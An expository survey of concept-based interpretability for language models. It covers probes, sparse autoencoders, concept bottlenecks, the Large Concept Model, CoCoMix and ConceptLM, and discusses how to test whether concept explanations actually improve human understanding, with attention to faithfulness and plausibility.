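# Do concept-level representations make language models easier to explain? The claims and how to test them

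## Concepts, representations and explanations in language models

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The model computes these likelihoods using only arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for its output directly from those numbers. One branch of research tries to describe the numbers in terms of concepts, meaning ideas that people already recognise, such as sport or legal language. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a concept as a description, in terms people understand, of a pattern the model has learned. Its examples include words that start with "anti-" and the names of capital cities.

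Researchers use the field's vocabulary loosely, so we define three terms here. A *concept representation* is a part of the model's internal state that researchers take to stand for an idea. A *concept label* is the wording they use to tell people what that idea is. A *concept explanation* is an account of one of the model's outputs in terms of named concepts and how much each contributed. A representation can be real but have the wrong label, in which case an explanation that uses the label will mislead people.

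### From a sentence to a score for the next word

Take the unfinished sentence "The fans waited for a late". The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It then works through a stack of layers. At every position in the text it keeps a running list of numbers, the *hidden state*, and each layer makes two additions to it, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026). An attention block adds information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block adds something it computes from that position alone:

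new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

By the last layer, the hidden state at "late" carries information about the whole sentence, fans included.

Finally, the model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. It holds a list of numbers for each token, as long as the hidden state. To get the logit, it multiplies this list and the hidden state entry by entry and adds up the results. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) writes the logit for token y as ℓ = h · W, where h is the hidden state and W is the list for y. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

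Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the state at "late" is (1.5, 2.0), the row for "goal" is (1.2, 0.4) and the row for "train" is (−0.2, 0.9). The logit for "goal" is then 1.5 × 1.2 + 2.0 × 0.4 = 2.6, and the logit for "train" is 1.5. If the vocabulary held only these two tokens, softmax would give "goal" a probability of 75% and "train" 25%.

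Suppose further that the state is the sum of two vectors, one that the model adds when the text concerns sport and one that it adds when somebody is waiting. Each logit then splits into two parts:

| Part of the hidden state | Vector | Adds to "goal" | Adds to "train" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Waiting | (−0.5, 1.0) | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Whole state | (1.5, 2.0) | 2.6 | 1.5 |

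The first row gives a simple concept explanation, that the model favours "goal" because of sport. We can therefore predict that subtracting the sport vector, which changes the state to (−0.5, 1.0), will lower the probability of "goal" from 75% to about 23%. Researchers call such a deliberate change an *intervention*. The same vector can also be used to tell from the numbers alone whether sport is present. The dot product of the sport vector, (2.0, 1.0), with the original state is 5, and with the state without sport it is 0.

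These figures are made up, but they illustrate the *linear representation hypothesis*. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates it in much the same way, by adding a vector for "dogs" to a vector for "jump" to get the state for "dogs jump". Real models fit the hypothesis better for some concepts than for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. Counterexamples refute the strong version. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, with examples ranging from the sentiment of film reviews to the latitude of places, but it is hard to refute because it only claims that some features are directions.

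The wording of the concept matters too. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers used a linear classifier to predict from the model's hidden states whether a square held a black or a white piece, and its accuracy was 62 to 75%. When they had it predict instead whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy at one layer reached 99%. The model represented the board in terms of whose turn it was, rather than the colours a human spectator would think of first.

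The table gives an exact split of the logits because the last step is only multiplication and addition (setting aside a rescaling that most models apply first). A direction in a middle layer passes through all the later layers, which do more than multiply and add. The best-known mathematical results on linear concepts also cover only the final layer.

### Where concepts and their labels come from

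Looking for concepts in single units of the network, or neurons, mostly fails because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Researchers therefore look for directions instead, using several methods that differ in who supplies the label and when.

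With a *probe*, a person labels examples of a concept after the model has been trained, then uses them to find a direction. To find a direction for sport, one would collect match reports and other news, label each text as sport or not, run them all through the model without changing it, and record the hidden states. A small classifier then learns to distinguish the two groups by their hidden states. If the classifier is linear, it computes w · h + b from a hidden state h, and the weights w are the direction. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method for comparison, which subtracts the average of the states without the concept from the average of those with it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example in which Bürger and colleagues ran true and false statements through small models such as Llama-3-8B and found that states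 from the middle layers predicted truth best.

A probe's accuracy depends on the examples used to train it. Karlekar and colleagues point out that directions found in one context often fail in another, and their test cases include harmful requests stated directly and harmful requests framed as role-play. A probe may also learn its task by memorization. Belinkov describes one remedy in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), which is to train a second probe on scrambled labels, which it can learn only by memorizing, and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. Linear probes tend to score well on this measure, while more complicated ones tend to score poorly. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present in the hidden state, not that the model uses it.

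A *sparse autoencoder* reverses the order: the directions come first and the labels afterwards. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. An encoder turns the state h into a list z of strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ by adding up the directions in those strengths. Training minimises

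‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many directions at once, with λ setting the balance. The stock is typically 16 to 128 times as large as the hidden state is long, according to Zhang and colleagues. Whatever the copy misses, h − ĥ, belongs to the *residual*, the part that no concept accounts for.

Autoencoders are trained without labels, so the directions they find have to be named afterwards. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to do this. They trained autoencoders on small models, including Pythia-70M, which has 512 numbers in each hidden state. They then gave GPT-4 samples of text on which a direction was active and asked for a description. One label reads "legal terms and court case references". Another lists the number 5, with weaker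 activity on personal names and some nouns, so it covers more than one concept. Researchers can also label a direction by multiplying it by each token's row in the unembedding matrix and looking at which logits it raises most. For example, a direction that most raises the logits for "food" and "Food" is labelled "food".

Some directions are hard to name, which is unsurprising because the training objective rewards an accurate copy built from few parts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) stresses that making such a copy is different from recovering any particular structure. It also reports that an autoencoder may split one concept across several directions, or let a specialised direction take over part of a broader one. An inactive "sport" direction is therefore weak evidence that sport is absent.

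Probes and sparse autoencoders are both *post-hoc* methods, which analyse a trained model without changing it. A *concept bottleneck* uses concepts that were labelled before the model learns its task. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, one part of the network maps the input to a short list of concept values, and a second part computes the prediction from that list alone. Training penalises errors on the concepts as well as errors on the final answer. The experiments used images. For knee x-rays, the list held ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, which radiologists had already graded. For photographs of birds, it held 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Because the prediction depends only on the concept values, a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur can correct that value and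 watch the predicted severity change.

Concept bottleneck models require a lot of labelling, because every training example needs a value for every concept. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes later variants that don't need people to write these labels. In one, a language model proposes the concepts and a program that matches images with text assigns their values, but the labels are still produced before the concept layer is.

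### Kinds of explanation

An explanation of why the model preferred "goal" can take several forms. A *token attribution* scores each piece of the input. For the example sentence, it might give "fans" a high score and "a" almost none. Many such methods use the gradient, which measures how much the logit would move if a token's numbers changed slightly. Integrated gradients, a more careful variant, adds up these gradients along a path from a blank baseline to the real input, so that the scores sum to the difference between the logit at the input and the logit at the baseline.

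Where a token attribution highlights the word "fans", a concept explanation would give the concept "sport". In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Bo and colleagues (2023) argue for concepts using restaurant reviews, where they expect readers to learn more from "Food" than from "lobster". That seems right for many readers, but concept explanations have an additional source of error. A token attribution scores words that are in the text, so only the scores are in doubt, whereas a concept explanation also adds a label that can be wrong.

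One can also ask the model to explain its output. A chatbot will readily give a reason for "goal", such as that fans go to matches, and some models write out their reasoning before they answer. These explanations come from the same process that produced "goal", but they may not describe it accurately. Feldhus and Kopf find that they score higher than other explanations on *plausibility*, meaning how convincing people find them, but are not guaranteed to have *faithfulness*, meaning a match with what actually produced the output. GPT-4's labels for an autoencoder's directions are also written by a model, but they describe directions in another model's hidden state, and anyone can test them on new text.

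Explanations can also be local or global. A *local* explanation covers one output, such as the finding that sport added 2.8 to the logit for "goal" in this sentence. A *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole class of inputs. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) build a global explanation from local ones, again with images. They take a direction for "striped" in a network that recognises animals and calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score for a single photograph of a zebra, which gives a local explanation. They then repeat the calculation for all the zebra photographs and report the share for which the score would rise. Local explanations alone do not give a global one, and those for two inputs of the same class may even contradict each other. One applicant's case is therefore weak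 evidence of whether a hiring model responds to gender in general.

### From image classifiers to language models

Probing began with language. Belinkov traces it to work on word embeddings in 2015, and a year later *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) applied linear probes to image networks. Concept-based explanations first became established for images. In 2018, Kim and colleagues presented *concept activation vectors*, directions that a user defines by supplying examples, and some of their concepts needed only 30 pictures from a search engine. Concept bottlenecks for faces and animals already existed in 2009, but they were less accurate than ordinary neural networks and fell out of favour until Koh and colleagues revived the idea in 2020. Concepts were harder to label in text, because an annotator may have to read an entire document to judge a single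 one. Tan and colleagues addressed this in 2023 by having ChatGPT propose extra concepts for film reviews, such as "Soundtrack", and fill in missing values. Sparse autoencoders, which had earlier been used to find edges in images, were applied to language models the same year, and by 2026 Lamsiyah and colleagues had reviewed 138 studies of them. Also in 2026, Madsen and colleagues published Steerling-8B, a general-purpose language model trained with a concept bottleneck from the start.

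## What is claimed for language models that work with concepts

Steerling-8B, like the earlier Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models, computes with labeled concepts. Other developers have built language models around "concepts", but they use the word for different things, and not all of them promise better explanations. In the Large Concept Model, which Meta released in December 2024, a concept is a whole sentence, and the developers expect people to find the model's output easier to read and edit. In CoCoMix, from February 2025, a concept is a direction from a sparse autoencoder, and the developers say the method makes a model more interpretable. In ConceptLM, from February 2026, a concept is a learned code for four tokens, and the developers make no claim about explanation.

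### The Large Concept Model: predicting the next sentence

An ordinary language model predicts one token at a time. *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to predict one sentence at a time. The paper defines a concept as "an abstract atomic idea" and assumes, for practical purposes, that each sentence is one concept.

A program first splits the text into sentences and breaks up the very long ones. An encoder called SONAR then turns each sentence into an *embedding*, a fixed-length list of numbers. Meta had trained SONAR earlier, largely on translation between English and 200 languages. The Large Concept Model takes the embeddings of the text so far and computes an embedding for the next sentence. SONAR's decoder turns that embedding back into words, in whichever of its languages the user wants. Barrault and colleagues trained only the Large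 Concept Model and left the encoder and decoder unchanged.

The main difficulty is that many sentences could come next. The simplest version of the model learned to minimise the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the real one, ‖x̂ − x‖². Suppose the next sentence is equally likely to be "They scored" or "It began to rain". The prediction with the smallest expected error is then the point halfway between the two embeddings, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence. The results fit this account. On a set of five-sentence stories, the simple version came closer to the real embeddings than any other version, but its sentences had little to do with the story. On a measure of how much the preceding text helps predict the new sentence, it scored 0.062, while a better version scored 1.137.

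The better version uses *diffusion*, a technique from image generators. During training, the researchers add random noise to the real embedding, and the model learns to remove it using the preceding sentences. To write a new sentence, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise in 40 steps, which lets it produce one plausible sentence rather than an average of several. Barrault and colleagues scaled this version up to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

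The introduction to "Large Concept Models" lists two benefits that sound like explainability: "Better readability of long-form output by a human" and "Facilitates local interactive edits by a user". Both concern the text that the model writes rather than why it wrote that text. The main experiments score the output automatically and don't have people read or edit it, so they don't test either claim directly.

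The measurement closest to readability is an automatic fluency score. On summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the Large Concept Model scored 0.767, and three ordinary models of similar size scored between 0.963 and 0.973. Barrault and colleagues suspect that such scores favour text by ordinary models, and they point out that summaries by people scored only 0.850, though that is still higher than their model's score. On summaries of much longer documents, their model scored higher than one of the three ordinary models and lower than the other two.

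The paper also tests a version that predicts a plan, a short description of the topic, before it writes each paragraph. Such a plan would be natural for a user to read or change, but the experiment measured only how coherent the finished text was, as judged by a Llama model (one of Meta's ordinary language models). The version with plans scored 2.82 out of 5, compared with 2.74 for the version without them.

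A user can already change a sentence in the middle of an ordinary model's answer and have the model continue from there. To support the claim about editing, an experiment would have to show that people edit more easily or get better results when the model works in sentences.

### CoCoMix: predicting a sparse autoencoder's concepts

*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) presents Continuous Concept Mixing (CoCoMix), which keeps next-token prediction and adds concepts to it. The concepts come from another model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, for which other researchers had already trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 directions.

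To prepare the training data, Tack and colleagues run GPT-2 on the text and score every direction at every position. The score estimates how much the direction mattered to GPT-2's prediction of the token that actually came next. It is the direction's strength multiplied by a gradient, much like the gradient scores for input tokens. The four directions with the highest scores become the targets for that position. The new model then learns to predict these four concepts from its own hidden state while it learns to predict the next token. Training minimises

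next-token error + 0.1 × concept error

The model also uses its concept predictions. It keeps the strongest ones, sets the rest to zero, and compresses the resulting list z into a single vector:

ĉ = W · z + b

Here W and b are learned, and each concept has its own column in W. The model inserts this vector after the token's hidden state, making the sequence h₁, ĉ₁, h₂, ĉ₂ and so on. The remaining layers process the whole sequence. Unlike in a concept bottleneck, the hidden states in CoCoMix continue alongside the concept vectors, so information can reach the output without passing through any listed concept.

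Most of the paper is about performance. A CoCoMix model with 1.38 billion parameters predicted unseen text as well as an ordinary model of the same size, though it was trained on 21.5% fewer tokens. But the abstract also states that CoCoMix "enhances interpretability and steerability" because people can inspect and change the concepts the model predicts. It calls this "a transparent way to guide the model's internal reasoning process".

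The main evidence for this is a set of steering examples from a model with 386 million parameters. *Steering* means strengthening or weakening a concept to change what the model writes. The researchers steered the model by multiplying its score for one concept by a constant between −10 and 10. They also amplified the same concept in GPT-2's autoencoder to check that it had a similar effect.

One of the researchers' two openings was "The best platform for buying tickets is the". Without steering, the CoCoMix model continued with a sentence about a "ticketing system". When the researchers amplified concept 23843, which they label "site address related", CoCoMix named Ticketmaster.com, and GPT-2 also produced a web address. When they amplified a concept for years and months, CoCoMix wrote "by the end of the year". The paper includes eight steered outputs from CoCoMix, covering six concepts.

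Some of the eight examples are weaker evidence than the Ticketmaster one. Amplifying a concept for dollars made the model quote a price of $25, but it also made the model recommend a "website". A mention of a website is therefore not specific to the website concept, although an actual address may be. In another example, Tack and colleagues amplified a concept labelled "Phone related" after the prompt "Latent concept modeling is a". GPT-2 wrote about an Android device, which fits the label, but the CoCoMix model wrote about a relational database and never mentioned phones. Tack and colleagues still count the CoCoMix output among those that match their concepts.

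These examples show that steering can work in this new design, but not how often, because the paper gives no success rate over a larger set of openings. It also doesn't compare the results with those from amplifying randomly chosen concepts, or report whether readers who don't know the label can guess which concept the researchers amplified.

The weights in W are a second piece of evidence. They were close to zero for 5.8% of the concepts, so those concepts contribute almost nothing to the vector ĉ, and someone explaining an output could safely leave them out. The weights are much less informative about the other 94%, because a concept with large weights matters only in sentences where the model predicts it.

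### ConceptLM: predicting learned codes

CoCoMix takes its concepts from an existing model. ConceptLM, by Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, learns its own during training. It first averages the hidden states of every four consecutive tokens into one vector:

c = (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄) / 4

The model divides this vector into segments (twelve in one of the smaller versions). Each segment has a *codebook*, a list of 64 learned vectors. During training, a procedure called *vector quantization* finds the codebook entry nearest to each segment and moves that entry a little closer to it. Over time, the entries come to cover the kinds of segment that occur in practice.

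A separate group of layers, working on the averaged vectors, predicts the next one. For every segment it gives each of the 64 entries a weight and adds up the entries in those proportions:

predicted segment = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₆₄e₆₄

It joins the predicted segments and adds the result to the hidden states the model uses to predict the next four tokens. Training penalises the squared distance between the predicted vector and the real one, errors in predicting the tokens, and a poor fit between codebooks and segments. Liu and colleagues call this *next concept prediction*. They argue that it helps because it is harder than predicting the next token, so the model has to learn longer-range patterns in the text.

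The claims for ConceptLM are about performance and efficiency. ConceptLM models built on GPT-2's design matched the performance of the largest ordinary version with 76% of its training tokens, or with 63% of its parameters. The paper contains no claim that ConceptLM is easier to explain and no experiment that tests this.

The same is true of the main text of the Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), which introduced the model's successor in September. The successor has 8.9 billion parameters and 32 codebooks with 128 entries each. It matched the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary model trained on the same data, after 51.3% of the tokens. The report does describe the codes as a "lightweight interface for domain adaptation", but this interface is for engineers. Retraining just the codebooks and the layers that predict from them, about 17 million parameters,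 raised the model's average score on two mathematics tests from 30.6 to 34.8. Such retraining would complicate the work of anyone who had labelled the codes, because it moves the entries and could change what they stand for.

ConceptLM's developers never promised explanations, so it would be unfair to criticise the model for not providing them. But the word "concept" may mislead readers into assuming that the model computes with ideas they would recognise.

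### Why these concepts may have no name

A sentence embedding can arguably be called a concept. SONAR can decode the same embedding into many languages, so the embedding seems to capture meaning rather than particular words. The Large Concept Model was trained only on English, yet it could summarise news in Vietnamese and Burmese.

But a meaning that is independent of language can still be too specific to have a name. Consider the sentence "The fans waited for a late goal". Its embedding has to encode football, waiting, lateness and the past tense for the decoder to reproduce the sentence, so the best description of the embedding is the sentence itself. Another sentence about football would have a different embedding, and nothing in the design marks what the two have in common. A researcher could use a probe to look for a shared "football" direction, but could do the same with an ordinary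 model's hidden states.

Decoding an embedding to see what it means isn't entirely reliable either. Barrault and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of 50 million pieces of text and decoded the results. Some embeddings kept their meaning under a lot of noise, while others lost it after a small change. The most fragile 5% typically came from links, reference numbers and similar material, but short technical phrases could also be more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length. A retrained decoder recovered more of the original meaning from equally noisy embeddings, so what a person reads depends on the decoder as well as the embedding. This matters because the embeddings the model predicts rarely match those of real sentences exactly.

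ConceptLM's codes are even further from ideas that people would name. The model groups tokens in fours, regardless of meaning. If each word were one token, the first group in our sentence would be "The fans waited for", and the goal they were waiting for would fall into the next group. Training rewards codes that fit the averaged hidden states and help with prediction. It doesn't reward matching a human idea, so any match would be a by-product.

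The codes can also be combined in very many ways. Twelve segments with 64 possible entries each allow 64¹², or about 5 × 10²¹, combinations, and the September model allows about 3 × 10⁶⁷. Labeling the individual entries would be more practical, since the smaller model has only 768 of them. However, each entry describes just a twelfth of a vector, and the model's predictions are blends of many entries. Liu and colleagues report that their models use nearly all the entries in their codebooks. This rules out a common failure in which most entries go unused, but an entry can be used constantly without having a meaning anybody could put into words.

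Some entries may still turn out to have recognisable meanings. Researchers could look for these meanings by collecting the passages that fall under each entry, as they do with a sparse autoencoder's directions. CoCoMix has an advantage because its concepts come from an autoencoder that anyone can study in advance, though Tack and colleagues label only six of the 32,768.

### Four different benefits

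When developers call a model more interpretable, they may have any of four benefits in mind:

- *Inspection*: a person can read off which concepts are active in the model's internal state.
- *Attribution*: a person can work out how much each concept contributed to an output.
- *Steering*: a person can change the output by changing a concept.
- *Understanding*: a person grasps what the model is doing well enough to know what to expect from it.

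Inspection, attribution and steering depend on the model and the tools for working with it. They don't guarantee understanding, which happens in a person's mind.

The earlier example, "The fans waited for a late", shows why. The hidden state was (1.5, 2.0), and we split it into a vector for sport and a vector for waiting. The same state can equally well be the sum of two vectors from a codebook, which we'll call code 17 and code 42:

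| Part of the hidden state | Vector | Adds to "goal" | Adds to "train" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 17 | (1.0, −0.5) | 1.0 | −0.65 |
| Code 42 | (0.5, 2.5) | 1.6 | 2.15 |
| Whole state | (1.5, 2.0) | 2.6 | 1.5 |

Anyone can inspect this state and see that both codes are active. The attribution is exact, since the contributions add up to the same logits as before. Steering also works, as subtracting code 17 lowers the probability of "goal" from 75% to about 37%. But the explanation "the model favours 'goal' because of code 17" doesn't let us predict whether code 17 would also favour "match" or "striker", or what it would do in a sentence about a court case. "Because of sport" rests on the same kind of arithmetic, but the label lets us use what we already know about sport to form expectations about other sentences.

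Those expectations depend on the label being accurate. Someone who knew that the researchers had amplified CoCoMix's "Phone" concept would have expected a sentence about phones and been wrong in the relational database example. The label made their prediction worse, even though they could inspect the concept and change it.

Of these four benefits, CoCoMix has the strongest claim to inspection, because the model is designed to compute a score for every concept and anyone can look at the scores. The evidence for steering is the eight examples. The evidence for attribution is less clear, because the paper's attribution scores measure which concepts mattered to GPT-2 and are used to select training targets. They don't show how much each concept contributed to the CoCoMix model's output. There is no evidence either way on understanding, since the researchers did not test whether people who saw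 the concepts could better predict what the model would do.

Understanding can also exist without the other three. Regular users of a chatbot can often guess how it will respond to a familiar kind of request without seeing its hidden states. A developer who claims that concepts help people understand a model therefore has to show that people understand it better with the concepts than without them.

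## What it means for a model to become more explainable to people

Before anyone can test whether concepts help people understand a model, the developer has to say who those people are, which behaviour they want to understand, and what they would have had instead of concepts.

### To whom, about what, and compared with what

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) identifies several meanings of the word "interpretable". A model may be simple enough for a person to work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Its parts may each have an intuitive meaning. Its training method may come with guarantees, for example that it always arrives at the same solution. Or the model may be opaque but come with useful explanations produced afterwards. A model can meet one of these standards and not another. For example, Steerling-8B has labelled concepts, but with eight billion parameters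 it is too large for anyone to work through its calculation by hand.

Even a part with a clear label can be hard to interpret. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Similarly, a concept's contribution can depend on which other concepts are on the list.

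*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) argues that a system is interpretable only to particular people. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) sorts people by what they need to know. A doctor wants the right diagnosis, a loan applicant may want to know whether the model made a mistake and how to appeal, and an auditor checks whether its decisions comply with the law. Expertise also affects how much information a person can take in at once. In an example from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), a clinician who thinks of autism and ADHD together as developmental diseases can use one label where a layperson might need two.

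The behaviour being explained can be a single output or a pattern across many outputs. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), these may require different kinds of understanding, so evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

The baseline is the easiest part to get wrong. If a developer compares a concept model with an ordinary one, the two models also behave differently, and one may simply be easier to predict. A classifier that calls every film review positive is perfectly predictable without any explanation. It is cleaner to keep the model and its outputs the same and vary only what people see:

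gain = accuracy with concept explanations − accuracy without them

To show that a concept bottleneck in particular helps, the developer would also have to compare this gain with the gain from good explanations of an ordinary model.

A complete claim might be that editors at a review website predict a classifier's verdicts on new reviews more accurately after studying its past verdicts with concept explanations than after studying the same verdicts without them. The claim is worth testing because it could be false.

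### Six premises

An argument from concepts to better understanding needs several premises, and each can fail while others hold:

1. *Recognition*: people recognise the concept from its label.
2. *Content*: the concept representation carries only what the label says.
3. *Use*: the model uses the concept as the explanation states, so that changing it changes the output by the stated amount.
4. *Coverage*: labelled concepts account for enough of the output, in few enough terms for a person to take in.
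5. *Prediction*: people who have studied the explanations predict the model's outputs better. Researchers call this ability *simulatability*.
6. *Task*: people do something else better as a result, such as catching the model's mistakes.

The philosopher Strevens (2024) argues that a person grasps a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. In this sense, someone who grasps the label "pacing" can tell which reviews discuss a film's pacing, which takes more than familiarity with the word.

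Content fails when a representation carries information beyond what its label names, which is called *leakage*. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. An explanation could then state exactly how the concept affects the output and still mislead people about what caused that output.

An explanation that lists more concepts covers more of the model's output but gives people more to read. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods, some of which produced 500 concepts. To keep the explanations short, it left out every concept whose normalised importance was 0.05 or less.

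If recognition and content hold, a person can read a new text and judge whether the concept is present. They can tell from use how its presence affects the output, and from coverage how far the listed concepts determine the output. Together, these four premises give a reason to expect people to predict the model better. That in turn gives some reason to expect better results on tasks that involve anticipating the model, such as deciding when to overrule it.

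### Three explanations of one film review

Suppose a classifier gives every film review a score and calls the review positive if the score is above zero. One review reads: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The example comes from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which describes a hypothetical classifier that has learned to treat the word "Iran" as a bad sign. To illustrate with our own numbers, let "Iran" contribute −1.9 to the score and the reviewer's disappointment −0.1. The total is −2.0, so the classifier calls the review negative.

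Here are three explanations of that verdict:

| Explanation | Quality | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Direction 311 contributed −1.9 and direction 58 contributed −0.1 | True but unreadable | Recognition |
| Disappointment contributed −2.0 | Readable but false | Use |
| Disappointment contributed −0.1, and the other −1.9 is unexplained | True and readable, but covers 5% of the output | Coverage |

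If "Hawaii" replaces "Iran" and contributes 0.5, the score rises to 0.4 and the verdict changes to positive. Would any of the explanations have helped a person predict this?

The numbered directions would not help people predict the verdict, because nothing connects direction 311 with Iran. A person who believed the false explanation would predict another negative verdict, since the reviewer is still disappointed. The explanation that covers 5% of the output would help very little, though people would at least know that something else mattered more. A person with no explanation might notice that the reviewer found the film interesting and correctly guess "positive", so the false explanation could leave people worse off than having none.

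A complete and accurate explanation would state that "Iran" contributed −1.9 and disappointment −0.1. This explanation satisfies the first four premises for this review. From it, a person can work out that the score would be −0.1 without "Iran", but not what "Hawaii" will add. To predict that, they would need more examples or a global explanation of how the classifier treats place names.

The complete explanation could still help people with a task such as finding the classifier's mistakes. Anyone who knows that a country's name is no evidence of a film's quality would see that the classifier had made a mistake here.

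### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Many people would probably find the false explanation in the table the most convincing, because disappointment is a sensible reason for a negative verdict. It is plausible but not faithful to how the model reached its verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse these two properties and that doing so is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but doesn't match how the model reached its prediction, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in it.

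Asking people whether an explanation looks right can't establish faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could judge this would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that when developers call a model "inherently interpretable", the claim needs to be verified. For example, researchers had described attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each position in a text, as inherently interpretable, but later studies cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful explanations.

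An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and they make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers.

A faithful explanation can also mislead people who misread it. Jacovi and Goldberg, whose paper includes the Iran example, examine classifiers in which one component selects some words and another gives a verdict based only on those words. Researchers had counted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second component receives nothing else. But the first component could decide the verdict itself and pass it on through the *pattern* of selected words, for example by choosing words near the beginning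 for positive reviews. To test for this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict the verdict from the words' positions alone. On IMDB film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for one of these classifiers and 54% for another, where chance was 50%. They note that this doesn't prove the second component used the pattern, but it does show that the selection carried information that people reading the words would miss, much as a concept can carry more information than its label describes.

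Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the calculation it describes, so it leaves out information and will be wrong about some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore suggest asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular purpose, and for which inputs.

In the chain of premises, faithfulness corresponds mainly to use. Plausibility isn't in the chain, because an explanation can convince people without helping them predict anything. Recognition is closer to readability, the term *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses for how well people can comprehend a concept. The paper estimates readability by checking whether the words that most strongly activate a concept are similar in meaning. It estimates faithfulness separately, by disturbing the concept in the hidden state and recording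 how much the output changes.

### Why the first four premises don't guarantee the last two

Accurate explanations may not improve prediction because people need to know about inputs the explanations don't cover, as the question about Hawaii showed. Another reason is that people may already predict the model well. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of film reviews, and a person reading the same reviews always judges them correctly. This person can predict the classifier with 95% accuracy by reporting their own judgement. Explanations can then add at most five percentage points, all from reviews the classifier gets wrong.

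Better prediction doesn't guarantee better performance on a task, either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether people could see how it calculated the price.

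In the first experiment, people who saw how a two-feature model calculated prices were better at predicting its prices. But they followed those prices no more closely than other people did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely to correct the model when it priced unusual apartments, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, far too high. In a later experiment, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and this difference essentially disappeared, which suggests that the detail of the calculation had distracted people. The experiments show that people can get better at predicting a model without getting better at using it. But the models used ordinary features such as floor area, so the experiments don't show how often concept explanations of language models distract people in this way.

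Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for such results. They distinguish three kinds of understanding: what the model will output, what the right answer is, and when the model is wrong. An explanation derived from the model can improve the first kind by itself, but it can improve the other two only if people bring some knowledge of the task, because it carries information about the model rather than about the right answer. In the film example, people can recognize "Iran contributed −1.9" as a mistake only if they already know that a film's setting shouldn't count against it.

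### Testing with people and without them

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation, which differ in cost and in what they can establish.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real people doing real tasks. If the explanations are for doctors, doctors use them to make diagnoses, and researchers check whether the doctors make fewer errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much explanations written by people help.

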